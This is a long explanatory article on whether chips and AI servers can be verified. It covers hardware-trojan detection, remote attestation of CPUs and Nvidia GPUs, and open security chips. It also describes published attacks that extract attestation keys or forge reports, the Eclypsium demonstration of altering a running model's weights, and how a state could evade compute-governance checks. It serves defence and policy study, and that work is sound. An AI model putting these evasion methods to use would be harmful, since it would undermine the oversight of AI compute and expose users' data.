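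This is enough to expose many substitutions. Huang dissolved the plastic from a collection of memory cards sold as the same Kingston product and found many different chips inside. But IRIS would miss a trojan as small as the single gate that Yang and colleagues added to the OR1200.

Electrical tests can check individual gates. Many chips have a test mode that links their flip-flops into long lines called scan chains. A tester shifts chosen values into the chain, lets the logic run for one clock cycle, shifts the results out and compares them with the values the design should produce. Scan tests are quick and don't damage the chip, and factories routinely use them to find defects.

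Factory tests don't find every defect, though. According to *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), the number of defective data-centre chips that get past these tests is at least ten times the industry's target. A trojan, unlike a defect, can evade detection by recognising the test mode and supplying the expected answers.

Huang proposes combining the two methods, so that any trojan big enough to fake the electrical test would show up in the infrared picture. He suggests a self-test that mixes values from the chip's normal operation into a checksum. A trojan would need its own flip-flops to keep track of those values, so it would take up more space as the test included more of them. He roughly estimates that on a 28-nanometre chip, tracking just a few bits would add several square micrometres of circuitry, enough to visibly change how that spot scatters infrared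 light. Flashbots similarly calculates that a trigger circuit that watches for one particular 64-bit number needs more than 100 gates.

These are estimates, and nobody has proved a minimum size for a trojan that beats the tests. The OR1200 attack shows why a proof would be difficult. Its trigger builds up electric charge instead of comparing numbers, so Flashbots's gate count doesn't apply to it. Newer chips also pack more logic into each blurred pixel, so the self-test would have to include more values.

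Measuring a chip's power use can also reveal unexpected circuits, but larger chips can hide larger trojans. *Two Countermeasures* reports that such measurements typically miss trojans smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. Even at the lower limit, a trojan with nearly 5 million transistors could escape detection on a chip with 50 billion. Designers can add circuits that check for trojans from inside the chip, but a dishonest factory could sabotage those too.

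IRIS also makes it harder to protect a chip from later tampering. The back of the silicon has to be bare, so the maker can't cover it with epoxy or a tamper-detecting mesh. Scan chains also give someone who holds the chip more ways to extract its secrets. The owner of a pocket device can inspect the chip and then glue over it. That doesn't help someone renting a server from a company she distrusts, because she would have to rely on whoever inspected and glued the chip.

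### What to compare the pictures with

The blue team could find replaced cells because it had a file listing which cell belonged where. Published RTL doesn't contain that information, so an outsider couldn't use OpenTitan's open logic, for example, to repeat the check on an OpenTitan chip.

Open RTL is more useful when the image of the chip is blurry. It shows the number and size of the memories a chip should have, which is roughly what IRIS can confirm. Huang says this is why IRIS works best on open designs. According to Flashbots, he has also proposed calculating how densely logic should fill each region, so that a large unexplained circuit would stand out. The mathematics still needs to be developed.

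An inspector could check a chip in detail just as well with a confidential layout as with a public one. Flashbots suggests that the factory show the layout and its kit to a few inspectors, who would confirm that the layout follows from the published netlist and that a photograph of the chip matches the layout. Other people could then compare their chips with the approved photograph. One honest inspector should be enough to expose a false match, but the factory would choose the inspectors. It might also object to the photograph, which would reveal much of what it wanted to keep secret.

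Inspectors may not need the whole layout. Puschner and colleagues published their photographs with reduced design files, and the file in their demonstration contained only the standard cells and the lowest layer of metal. A factory might be more willing to share that file than the full layout. The check would cover the cells but not the wiring above them, so a trojan made by rerouting a few upper wires could go undetected.

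Factories may also hesitate to trust the laboratory that runs the microscope with their designs. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes an AI model trained only on synthetic images to trace circuits in microscope photographs. On real photographs, it did better than a model trained on the few real ones available. Because the synthetic images come from distorted designs, the factory could give the model to a laboratory it doesn't trust. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) examines another approach, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. In either case, somebody with the true layout still has to compare it with the traced circuits, and the buyer has to trust that person.

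A chip's layout doesn't have to be public for someone to check that the finished chip matches it, but outsiders would still need the RTL to judge whether the design itself is sound.

Inspectors without the layout can compare chips with one another and look for any that differ. This could catch a few altered chips in an otherwise clean batch, but not a trojan that every chip shares.

### Destroying a sample

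The most detailed inspections destroy the chip, so they can cover only a sample. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of the chips and inspectors examine n of them at random, each chip they pick is clean with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a sample of 300, that chance is about 95% if 1% of the chips are altered, but 0.3% if only one in 100,000 is.

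To get back to 95%, they would have to destroy about 300,000 chips. If the batch held only 100,000 chips and one was bad, they would have to destroy 95,000.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise only half, as the blue team first did with replaced cells at 28 nanometres, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 78%. If the attacker has swapped cells that look identical, the chance is zero however many chips the inspectors destroy.

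Sampling works best against widespread changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats a backdoor in an entire production run as a more serious threat from governments than physical attacks on individual chips. Inspecting a single chip well could expose such a backdoor. Sampling also deters cheating that needs many chips. A government that secretly altered 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators to hide a training run would face the 95% odds of detection.

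Inspecting a sample of chips does little against an attacker who needs to modify only one. Harack and colleagues give the example of a cluster of AI chips that exchange unencrypted data, where one modified device could read everything that passes. They add that there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no tampering in the sample doesn't show that any particular chip outside it is unmodified.

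It also matters who chooses the sample. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the Flashbots forum, argues that it isn't enough for buyers to purchase spare chips and test them. A company that runs secure servers also has to convince its customers, who may suspect it of colluding with the manufacturer. The notes suggest registering every chip publicly, using a public random number to choose which ones to destroy, and assigning the rest to buyers at random.

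Random assignment is this plan's most useful defence against rare alterations. Inspectors would probably still miss one bad chip in 100,000, but the attacker could no longer choose who received it unless he could also swap chips during delivery. To keep inspectors honest, the organisers could secretly include some chips they had altered on purpose. But a destroyed chip can't sign a message to prove which chip it was, so a dishonest inspector could still frame a manufacturer with photographs of something else.

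### Checking the chip while it is being made

Harack and colleagues conclude that rivals who need to trust an advanced chip may have to jointly oversee its design and manufacture, which leading manufacturers would resist to protect their trade secrets. The alternative is a slower chip that is simple enough to inspect after it is made.

The Oxford initiative took up the first option in April 2026 with *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026). The paper sets out a threat model that runs from design through manufacturing and identifies where an attack would do the most damage. Ilhan works at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. The team reviewed the available countermeasures and found that none is sufficient alone. It recommends several layers of defence, with the strictest checks for the chips and production steps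 where a successful attack would do the most harm. The chip that holds a server's secret keys would presumably get much stricter checks than the one that controls its fans.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* instead sorts attackers into tiers. Against the two weaker tiers, protection only has to make cheating more expensive than obeying the rules. Against governments, the goal is for an attack to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as international nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show tampering.

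Ilhan and colleagues want neutral authorities to do the verification, with data shared in ways that protect the factories' secrets. That data could include measurements that factories already take during production. A patent by Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing* (2021), proposes building a three-dimensional image from these measurements and comparing it with one built from the layout, to reveal added circuits or swapped masks. This would not require destroying the chip or seeing through its finished wiring. However, a dishonest factory could supply false measurements, so the neutral authority would need some control over the instruments.

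Supply-chain tracking addresses a different danger, that someone swaps the chip later. *Silicon Provenance*, from the semiconductor trade association SEMI, describes a framework that records every manufacturing step for each device. A speaker from the chip company AMD presented it. Good records might have exposed the engineering samples that someone mixed into the parts for Huang's robot controllers. They wouldn't reveal a trojan in the masks, because a chip with a trojan can still have accurate records.

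Designers can also make tampering harder through logic locking, which adds extra gates to the circuit so that it works properly only after someone loads a secret key. The factory never receives the key, so it can't sell working copies, and it may also struggle to work out where a trojan would be useful. Bellemare lists the technique among the ways to prove that a chip was made as designed. But Flashbots points out that it mainly reassures the designer, and a user who doubts the designer gains nothing from a key that the designer holds. Huang adds that anyone who learns the key can bypass the simplest kind of locking with a few gates. The factory might get the key from another company that handles the chip, and NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) warns that companies along the chain may collude in an attack.

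## What does remote attestation prove about a running device?

Remote attestation proves only that someone holding a particular secret key recently signed a particular list of hashes. To conclude that a genuine chip is running trustworthy software, a Verifier must also assume several other things, most importantly that the key exists only inside that chip. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, but much less safe when the Verifier's opponent owns the servers.

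Companies use attestation anyway because it is far easier than inspecting a chip. It doesn't damage the chip, and a Verifier in another country can repeat it as often as needed.

### One attestation from start to finish

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), better known as RFC 9334, provides the usual names for the parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, not a standard. The device is the Attester. The Verifier examines the evidence the device sends, and the Relying Party uses the Verifier's verdict to decide what to do. An Endorser vouches for the device, and a Reference Value Provider supplies the known-good hashes. The manufacturer typically fills both roles.

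For example, a hospital may want to upload patient records to a rented server. The server is the Attester, the hospital is the Relying Party, and the hospital's security team can act as the Verifier.

The process starts at the factory, where the chip receives or generates a secret key. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. Birkholz and colleagues point out that even if the chip generates the secret key itself, the factory must protect its handling of the public key. An attacker who substituted his own public key would get a certificate for a device he controls.

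When the server starts, each stage of its software hashes the next stage before running it. In RFC 9334's example, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), and the bootloader hashes the operating system's kernel. A modified bootloader could give a false hash for the kernel, but its own hash would already be recorded where the bootloader can't change it. Nothing hashes the read-only code, so the Verifier has to trust the manufacturer's account of that code.

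The Verifier now sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce. The server signs the nonce together with the hashes and sends back the result. Without the nonce, a dishonest operator could save a good report, install different software and send the old report to anyone who asked. A correct nonce shows that the server signed the report after the Verifier chose the number, but not when the server computed the hashes. If the server last started six months ago, the hashes may be six months old.

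Finally, the Verifier checks the report. She follows the chain of certificates from the key that signed the report up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which she already has. She confirms that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of the certificates, and she compares each hash with its reference value. If everything matches, the hospital uploads the records.

A hospital without a security team could ask an outside company to be the Verifier. The server could get a verdict from the company and send it to the hospital, or the hospital could forward the server's evidence to the company. Either way, the hospital has to trust the company as well as the manufacturer.

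### Trusted execution environments

Verifying what software a server started with doesn't stop the operator from reading the server's memory afterwards. Cloud providers therefore combine attestation with trusted execution environments such as SGX. As Bruce Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), these environments let one company run the chip, another secure it, and the customer control the data. For example, Microsoft can run a server with an Intel processor without seeing what its customer computes there.

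Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud operator doesn't have. All three designs are closed. According to Flashbots, the security of SGX and TDX depends on microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, which outsiders can't audit.

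### How Nvidia's GPUs attest

Most AI work runs on GPUs, which have to hold data unencrypted in their own memory while computing on it. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in the Blackwell generation. To protect data, the GPU has to work with a virtual machine protected by TDX or SEV-SNP, and the two encrypt the data that passes between them.

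*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an H100 attests. Nvidia fuses a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key, partly from measurements of its own security settings, and certifies it with the identity key. The GPU signs reports with this second key rather than the identity key.

The Verifier, a program inside the protected virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from Nvidia's driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver, then checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. Next, it requests the signed report, which contains 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions, so the Verifier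 can download the right reference values from another Nvidia service and compare the measurements with them. Programs can run on the GPU only after these checks succeed, according to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

The virtual machine needs its own attestation because a remote user otherwise has no reason to trust the GPU's Verifier. Intel offers a service that checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and combines the two results.

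Attestation works even though the design is closed. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University had to work out how the system operates from patents, presentations and experiments, because only part of the driver was open source. They couldn't establish which of two small processors on the GPU signs the reports. Nvidia's patents point to one, and a presentation points to the other. A user can check the device's state without knowing which processor signs, but someone checking whether the design is sound would need to know.

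Nvidia plays nearly every role in this process. It vouches for the GPU and signs the reference values.

Nvidia runs the service that lists revoked certificates, and it will also act as the Verifier for customers who don't want to run the check themselves. A successful result therefore means that Nvidia made this GPU and that the GPU started with firmware and settings Nvidia approves of.

Remote attestation, like any check of a device's state, doesn't settle a claim about the device's workload. The virtual machine's report can include a hash of the program that sends work to the GPU, but a treaty inspector would still have to know what that program does.

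### What the report takes for granted

The first assumption is that the manufacturer is honest. A dishonest one could certify a key that isn't in any chip, or approve firmware with a back door. A government could also force an honest manufacturer to cooperate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, discusses national security letters, which are secret US government demands for records. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The employee speculates that Intel and AMD keep copies of their processors' root keys, which the government might then be able to obtain with such a letter. Nobody outside the companies can easily check whether these copies exist.

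Attestation also assumes that the key never left the chip, since anyone with a copy can forge reports.

The last assumption is that the chip matches a sound design. Attestation covers firmware and settings, not circuits. A server chip with a trojan like the one in the OR1200 processor would still have its genuine key and compute the correct hashes.

### Attacks on attestation

In 2025, researchers showed that attackers can extract keys from the chip. The Ritual employee's post describes two attacks from that autumn, both needing physical access to the server and about $1,000 of equipment. WireTap obtained a signing key from a system with Intel's SGX, and TEE.fail extended the result to newer systems with TDX. The TEE.fail team forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed Intel's standard check at the highest level of trust. The WireTap team used a forged report to join a blockchain's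 test network, which then sent them a secret intended only for genuine secure machines.

SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail also works against AMD's SEV-SNP and breaks the attestation of Nvidia GPUs. The GPU's attestation relies on a protected virtual machine on the processor, and that virtual machine was the weak point.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes a 2026 attack on another assumption, that a processor reading its encrypted memory gets the latest data. On Intel's TDX, an attacker could use it to take over a protected virtual machine and forge attestation. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* covers a flaw in AMD's design that a malicious cloud operator could exploit with software alone, without physical access, to read a customer's memory and forge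 attestation reports.

| Attack | Systems affected | Assumption that failed | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | The key stays in the chip | Intel: out of scope |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Encrypted memory is safe from someone with physical access | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia GPU attestation | The key stays in the chip | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
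| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | The design is sound | AMD: firmware updates |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Memory returns the latest data | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

"Out of scope" means the vendor never promised to stop that kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks are out of scope. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports the same answer from both companies. AMD's notice *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the company plans no fix for an attack that requires access to the motherboard.

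AMD has, however, offered updates for at least one physical attack that it places outside its threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* notice offers them as an extra precaution. New firmware could help against that attack, but it can't repair the memory encryption that WireTap and TEE.fail defeated, so the Ritual employee expects those weaknesses to last as long as the hardware does.

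Nvidia takes a slightly different position, promising in its white paper to protect against "basic" physical attacks, including eavesdropping on the connections to a server's memory, but not against "sophisticated" ones. TEE.fail's equipment was cheap enough that a customer might have expected the attack to count as basic. But the memory that the attack targeted was attached to the server's main processor, which Nvidia doesn't make.

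The vendors' position is defensible for ordinary cloud computing. Large data centres have armed guards and biometric locks, and an employee who attached unauthorised equipment to a server would risk being noticed. Customers mostly need protection from remote attackers and curious administrators, and attestation still makes it harder for either to get at their data.

Remote attestation in today's products is a poor fit for AI governance on its own. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want chips that can report on how their owners use them, and conclude that such chips must resist well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. A government hiding a training run would control the data centre's guards, so it could easily carry out an attack that takes $1,000 and 15 uninterrupted minutes. The published attacks show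 that today's products need other safeguards against such an opponent, such as tamper-proof enclosures or visits from inspectors, though they don't show that attestation is useless.

### Which machine, and where?

Even when attestation hasn't been broken, the report doesn't show where the device is. Google publishes the firmware that its protected virtual machines run. The Ritual employee points out that he could run the same firmware on a computer in his basement, and its TDX report would look just like one from a Google data centre. Because the physical attacks are so cheap, a customer has good reason to want to know which of the two machines she is using.

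Intel has proposed a remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The tools weren't available when the post appeared. The statement would reassure a customer who trusts Google's guards, but it would do little for a treaty inspector, because she suspects the operator who signs it.

A user may also check a genuine server and then send her data to a different one without noticing. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on protocols that combine attestation with an encrypted internet connection. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this kind of diversion. The affected systems include the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages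 privately. RFC 9334 had already stated that evidence must be securely tied to the environment it describes, but it did not specify how.

### What does a matching hash mean?

If every assumption holds and every hash matches, the Verifier knows exactly which firmware the device started with, but the hashes give no information about what that firmware does.

For example, anyone can download Nvidia's reference values from a public service that covers drivers, GPU firmware and network cards, according to an IETF wiki page. But most of the code behind those hashes is secret, so a user can confirm that her GPU has the approved firmware but can't find out whether that firmware records her data.

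To learn what the code does, the Verifier needs either the source code and a reproducible build, or an auditor she trusts who has checked the code. The software's openness therefore matters, but the circuits can stay secret if she is willing to trust the manufacturer about them.

Cloud companies publish only part of what a customer needs to check the code behind a hash. Google publishes its firmware as a compiled file but not the source, so outsiders have to reverse-engineer it. Microsoft has published the source of the software layer that manages its protected virtual machines, but it doesn't offer a reproducible build, so a customer can't confirm that the published source produced the hash in her report. The Ritual employee concludes that customers of both companies end up trusting the operator.

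Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is a more ambitious attempt. When Apple announced it in 2024, it promised to publish every production version of the server software in a public log. A user's phone would encrypt each request so that only servers that attested to running software in the log could read it. Apple couldn't quietly install special software on a few servers, because either phones would not send them requests or the software would be in the log for researchers to examine. Apple also released the source code of some security-critical parts, though researchers have to study much of the rest in compiled form.

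The log makes Apple's software much easier to check, but it doesn't make the hardware more open. Apple designed the chips, the software and the service, so users don't get the separation between operator and chipmaker that Schneier describes. Flashbots adds that Apple stores the chips' secret keys in fuses, which can be hard to defend against a physical attacker because a blown fuse is a relatively large feature on the chip.

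A device can hash an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, like any other file. But publishing the weights would help the Verifier less than publishing source code, since nobody can reliably work out a model's behaviour by reading its weights. Someone would have to test the model. Attestation could then show that a server loaded the tested model, which would let many users benefit from one careful evaluation.

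Even that would cover only the moment of loading. In October 2026, Scripps News carried a CNN report that the security firm Eclypsium had altered a model's weights in the memory of an Nvidia system while the model was in use. In one demonstration, the altered model told someone with chest pain to stay at home. The attack required certain security settings to be off, and Nvidia replied that strong memory protections would block it. A hash computed before the change would still have matched. This is the same gap between time of check and time of use, so the Verifier needs evidence that the memory was protected as well as evidence of what the server loaded.

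### Two standards from 2026

The confidential computing company OPAQUE has developed two specifications that apply attestation to AI more directly. One of them, TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), is for AI agents. It produces a signed record that links the hardware environment to the software, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) compares it to a tamper-resistant receipt. TRACE uses the roles defined in RFC 9334. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it.

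The record would come closer to a workload claim than a list of firmware hashes does, but the hardware can attest only to the program that writes the record. If that program misses some of the agent's actions, the record will be incomplete even though its signature is valid. Someone therefore has to review the recording software, which is easier because the specification and reference versions are open.

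The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would oversee TRACE. The announcement cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks but no test results, and download counts don't indicate whether anyone can forge a record. The announcement also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mention of the coalition.

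OPAQUE's other specification, the Weight Custody Manifest, is for companies that want customers to be able to run a valuable model on the customers' own servers but not copy it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* explains the procedure. The model arrives encrypted. The customer's server requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and returns attestation evidence that ties the challenge to the running software and to a fresh encryption key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness. If everything meets the model developer's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only the attested software can open.

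The specification comes with 91 tests, but they cover only the logic of the protocol. They use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. The public demonstration runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program with a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that the protocol works on real hardware, but it doesn't show that the protocol can withstand an attack.

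Such a test would matter a great deal because the customer is the potential thief and may have the server in his own building. He can take as long as he likes with it, and he is well placed to carry out all the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised key or one that an attacker has already extracted. The developer can revoke a stolen key once she learns of the theft, but by then the customer may have decrypted and copied the weights.

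## Do open-source security chips deliver both properties?

Open-source security chips let outsiders check most of their logic, which the makers of closed chips don't allow. But none yet lets a buyer confirm that the chip she received contains the published circuit and nothing else.

OpenTitan is a stand-alone security chip for laptops and servers. Caliptra is a small block that chipmakers can build into larger chips, including AI accelerators. Betrusted is Huang's pocket device with the inspectable keyboard, and Precursor is its successor. Both are built around an FPGA, a chip of regular, reprogrammable logic whose circuit is set by a configuration file loaded after manufacture.

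| | Design soundness | Manufacturing match | Device state | Workload claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | Outsiders can check the RTL | Not from the published files, which leave out the layout | Yes, if the Verifier trusts whoever certified the keys | No |
| Caliptra | Outsiders can check the block but not the chip around it | Not from the published files, which leave out the layout | Yes, if the Verifier trusts the chipmaker | No |
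| Betrusted and Precursor | Outsiders can check the configuration but not the FPGA's own design | Yes for the keyboard and display, only roughly for the FPGA | The owner can check it, but outsiders have to trust her | No |

The last column is the same throughout because none of these projects records the work a device does after it starts.

### OpenTitan

The OpenTitan chip checks a computer's firmware before letting it run, and it stores the computer's keys. By March 2026, Chromebooks with the chip were on sale, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip company, makes the chip, and lowRISC, a British non-profit, maintains the design. Google was preparing to use it in its own data centres later in 2026. In *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), Google had planned the first Chromebooks for 2025 and expected to use the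 chip in its data centres soon after.

ITOps Times reports that Google and its partners have published the RTL, its test code, reference firmware and instructions for building the design into products. More than 40,000 tests run every night, and Google puts their coverage above 90%. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercise, so high coverage doesn't mean they are likely to set off a trojan with a rare trigger.

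The layout, the factory's process and some circuit blocks, typically memories and analogue parts, stay closed. Google describes the chips as "transparent and independently verifiable", which is fair for the logic but not for the finished chip. Google also points out that anyone may manufacture OpenTitan. A company would need a factory's confidential design kit, its own layout and replacements for the closed blocks, so this permission is mainly useful to other chip companies.

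Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes tests on real chips by a German security laboratory, working with Google and lowRISC. The team etched and milled away the packaging to expose the silicon. They then looked for side channels, physical signals such as power use that can reveal a key. They also used lasers and electromagnetic pulses to make the chip malfunction at critical moments. The laboratory's site, but not OpenTitan itself, holds the highest level of certification under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products.

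Openness helped because other laboratories can repeat the tests with the project's public test tools. The laboratory calls OpenTitan's security model robust but gives no figures for the results of its attacks. The tests measured resistance to attack, so a chip with a well-hidden trojan could have passed them.

### Caliptra

A data centre contains processors, GPUs, network cards and storage drives from many companies, often with different roots of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022 to give all these devices the same open root of trust, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). The CHIPS Alliance (2024), a Linux Foundation group for open chip design, publishes the specification. The RTL and firmware are open source, and chipmakers are supposed to use them unmodified so that one careful review covers all their chips.

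Each chip has its own random secret, stored in scrambled form in its fuses. At start-up, Caliptra's hardware unscrambles the secret and derives a first key from it. Caliptra then derives another key by combining the secret material with a hash of the firmware it is about to run and with the chip's security settings, such as whether debugging is on. Each key signs a certificate for the next. If someone changes the firmware, the derived key changes too, so the chip can't sign with the approved version's key.

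In the simpler of Caliptra's two modes, the chipmaker's start-up code hashes each piece of firmware before running it and deposits the hash with Caliptra, which later signs the whole collection. That start-up code may be closed-source, and if it deposits a false hash, Caliptra will sign it. Version 2.0 added a second mode in which Caliptra authorises the rest of the chip's firmware, but the chipmaker's controller still fetches the files and runs some of its own code first.

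The open block also depends on other closed parts. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a set of conference slides, shows that the chipmaker surrounds the block with memories, fuses and a noise source for generating random numbers. The specification does not cover analogue circuits, parts supplied by the factory or the physical design. A chipmaker that could predict the noise source's output could work out every chip's secret and forge attestation reports, even if the published RTL were flawless and the chipmaker had copied it exactly.

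The specification gives the owner some protection against a factory that keeps copies of the secrets. When a new chip arrives, the owner can have it burn extra random data into its fuses, which gives it a new key that nobody can derive from the factory secret alone. The owner has to register that key carefully, because a thief who had the factory secret could try to register a forged one. This works well for an owner who distrusts the factory, but an outsider who distrusts the owner would want to oversee the registration.

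Reviewers have examined the open part fairly thoroughly. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to review an early version (*Public Report*, 2023), and Bryankel says that independent firms do formal verification and that the project publishes test results with each release. But according to the specification, the block occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre, or roughly a three-thousandth of the area of a large AI accelerator. Most of the rest of such a chip is likely to remain a trade secret.

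The block's small size could make it easier to inspect. It is smaller than any of the areas that Puschner and colleagues photographed in their contest, so a laboratory could compare it with a layout much faster than it could compare a whole accelerator. Somebody would still have to supply the layout, and inspectors would also have to check the circuits connected to the block.

It is harder to find out which products contain Caliptra. According to the specification, Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. Mains (2026), in *CHIPS Alliance 2025*, reports widespread adoption in chips for cloud computing, memory and storage, without naming any. The chip company Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its TCU line of security chips. In Axiado's version, the chip's identity depends on one of the company's own circuits, which derives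 a fingerprint from tiny manufacturing differences. None of these sources identifies an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra, although Nvidia and AMD, which both make accelerators, helped to found the project.

### Betrusted and Precursor

Huang designed Betrusted around three principles, which he sets out in his bunniestudios essay. The first is that complexity makes a device harder to verify. Owners can use software to help check a complicated device, but then they have to trust the software and the computer it runs on. Huang wants them to be able to check the device by eye instead, or ask a friend who can.

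His second principle is to verify the whole system, because a perfect processor can't protect a message if the keyboard records it first, so he made Betrusted's keyboard and display inspectable too. He argues that the owner probably doesn't need to look at every transistor in the display, since there are too few to build a useful attack from.

Two readers of the essay were less sure. One pointed out that chipmakers have long used transistors that look normal but behave differently to make their chips harder to copy, and that an attacker could do the same. This objection applies to nearly any visual inspection. Another reader suggested that someone could hide a tiny modern processor on the edge of the glass. That is easier to deal with, because an owner who knows to look there can examine the edge too.

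The third principle is that owners should verify and seal their own devices. If a central authority checks the hardware and generates the keys, owners are exposed to anything that can go wrong between that authority and them. An owner who has checked her device and generated the keys inside it can seal it, so she doesn't have to inspect it again every time she leaves it unattended.

The processor was the hardest part, because nobody can inspect a modern one at home. Huang put an open processor design on a Xilinx Spartan-7 FPGA, so the processor is largely a file that experts can review and the owner can compile and hash like any other software.

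The FPGA could still have a trojan in its silicon, so Huang adds a random number to the source code before compiling it, which changes where each part of the processor ends up on the chip. An attacker at the factory who alters a few of the FPGA's logic cells can't know whether they will hold part of the encryption circuit, part of the keyboard controller or nothing. To be sure of affecting a useful circuit, the attacker would have to alter much of the chip. Huang expects this to make the chip noticeably larger, which a non-destructive X-ray could reveal.

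Huang compares random placement to shuffling where programs sit in a computer's memory, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out. The defence would do less against a trojan in the parts of an FPGA that can't move, such as the circuit that loads the configuration file.

The owner also has to trust the compiler. When Huang wrote the essay, the FPGA still needed Xilinx's closed compiler. Volunteers were developing an open replacement and working out what each bit in the configuration file does. He argued that knowing even some of the bits would help, because reviewers could notice if a file switched on a feature they had never seen in use. The owner still needs a computer she can trust to run these tools, so the problem in the first principle arises again.

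Betrusted has also had trouble with its seal, which relies on the FPGA's built-in encryption to protect the configuration file and keys. The best attack Huang knew of needed about 24 hours with the device. In 2020, a commenter pointed out a new attack that took about an hour and that Xilinx couldn't block with software. Huang replied that his team was adopting the defences that the researchers who found the attack had recommended. He had already suggested gluing shut the connections that such attacks use, and storing the key in memory that loses its contents if anyone interrupts the battery.

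### A chip designed for inspection

Huang has since designed his own 22-nanometre security chip, described in bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*. The chip's processor comes from Precursor, and its polished back is bare so that owners can photograph the silicon with his infrared method. Huang reported in *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* (2026) that the first batch of evaluation boards left the factory in June.

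Huang couldn't have afforded to make the chip alone. A company called Crossbar was developing a security chip and wanted his advice on open source. He agreed on condition that he could put his own processor in some of the chip's unused space. The chip therefore also contains the proprietary ARM processor that Crossbar chose, but the Baochip version uses Huang's instead.

Most of the RTL is public, but the USB connection, the analogue parts and the bus (the shared wiring that carries data between the chip's parts) are closed. Huang describes the closed parts as effectively wires, since whatever goes in at one end should come out unchanged at the other. He admits that this doesn't rule out a back door. The bus is an awkward part to keep closed because much of the chip's secret data must cross it.

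Publishing the RTL quickly exposed a possible weakness that the buyer of a closed chip would probably never have heard about. In a comment below the announcement, a reader who had looked through Crossbar's encryption circuit said it seemed to use a defence against side channels that researchers showed in 2005 to be inadequate. Huang, who hadn't designed or reviewed that circuit, replied that this was quite possible and that his own software used a different defence. Crossbar later published a response about its design choices.

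A board with the custom Baochip costs about $9, compared with about $600 for the FPGA-based Precursor, according to Crowd Supply's *Xous 0.10.0*, a release note by Huang. But the owner of a custom chip can't compile the processor herself or randomly change where it sits on the chip, as she can with an FPGA. She can instead inspect the chip in an infrared photograph.
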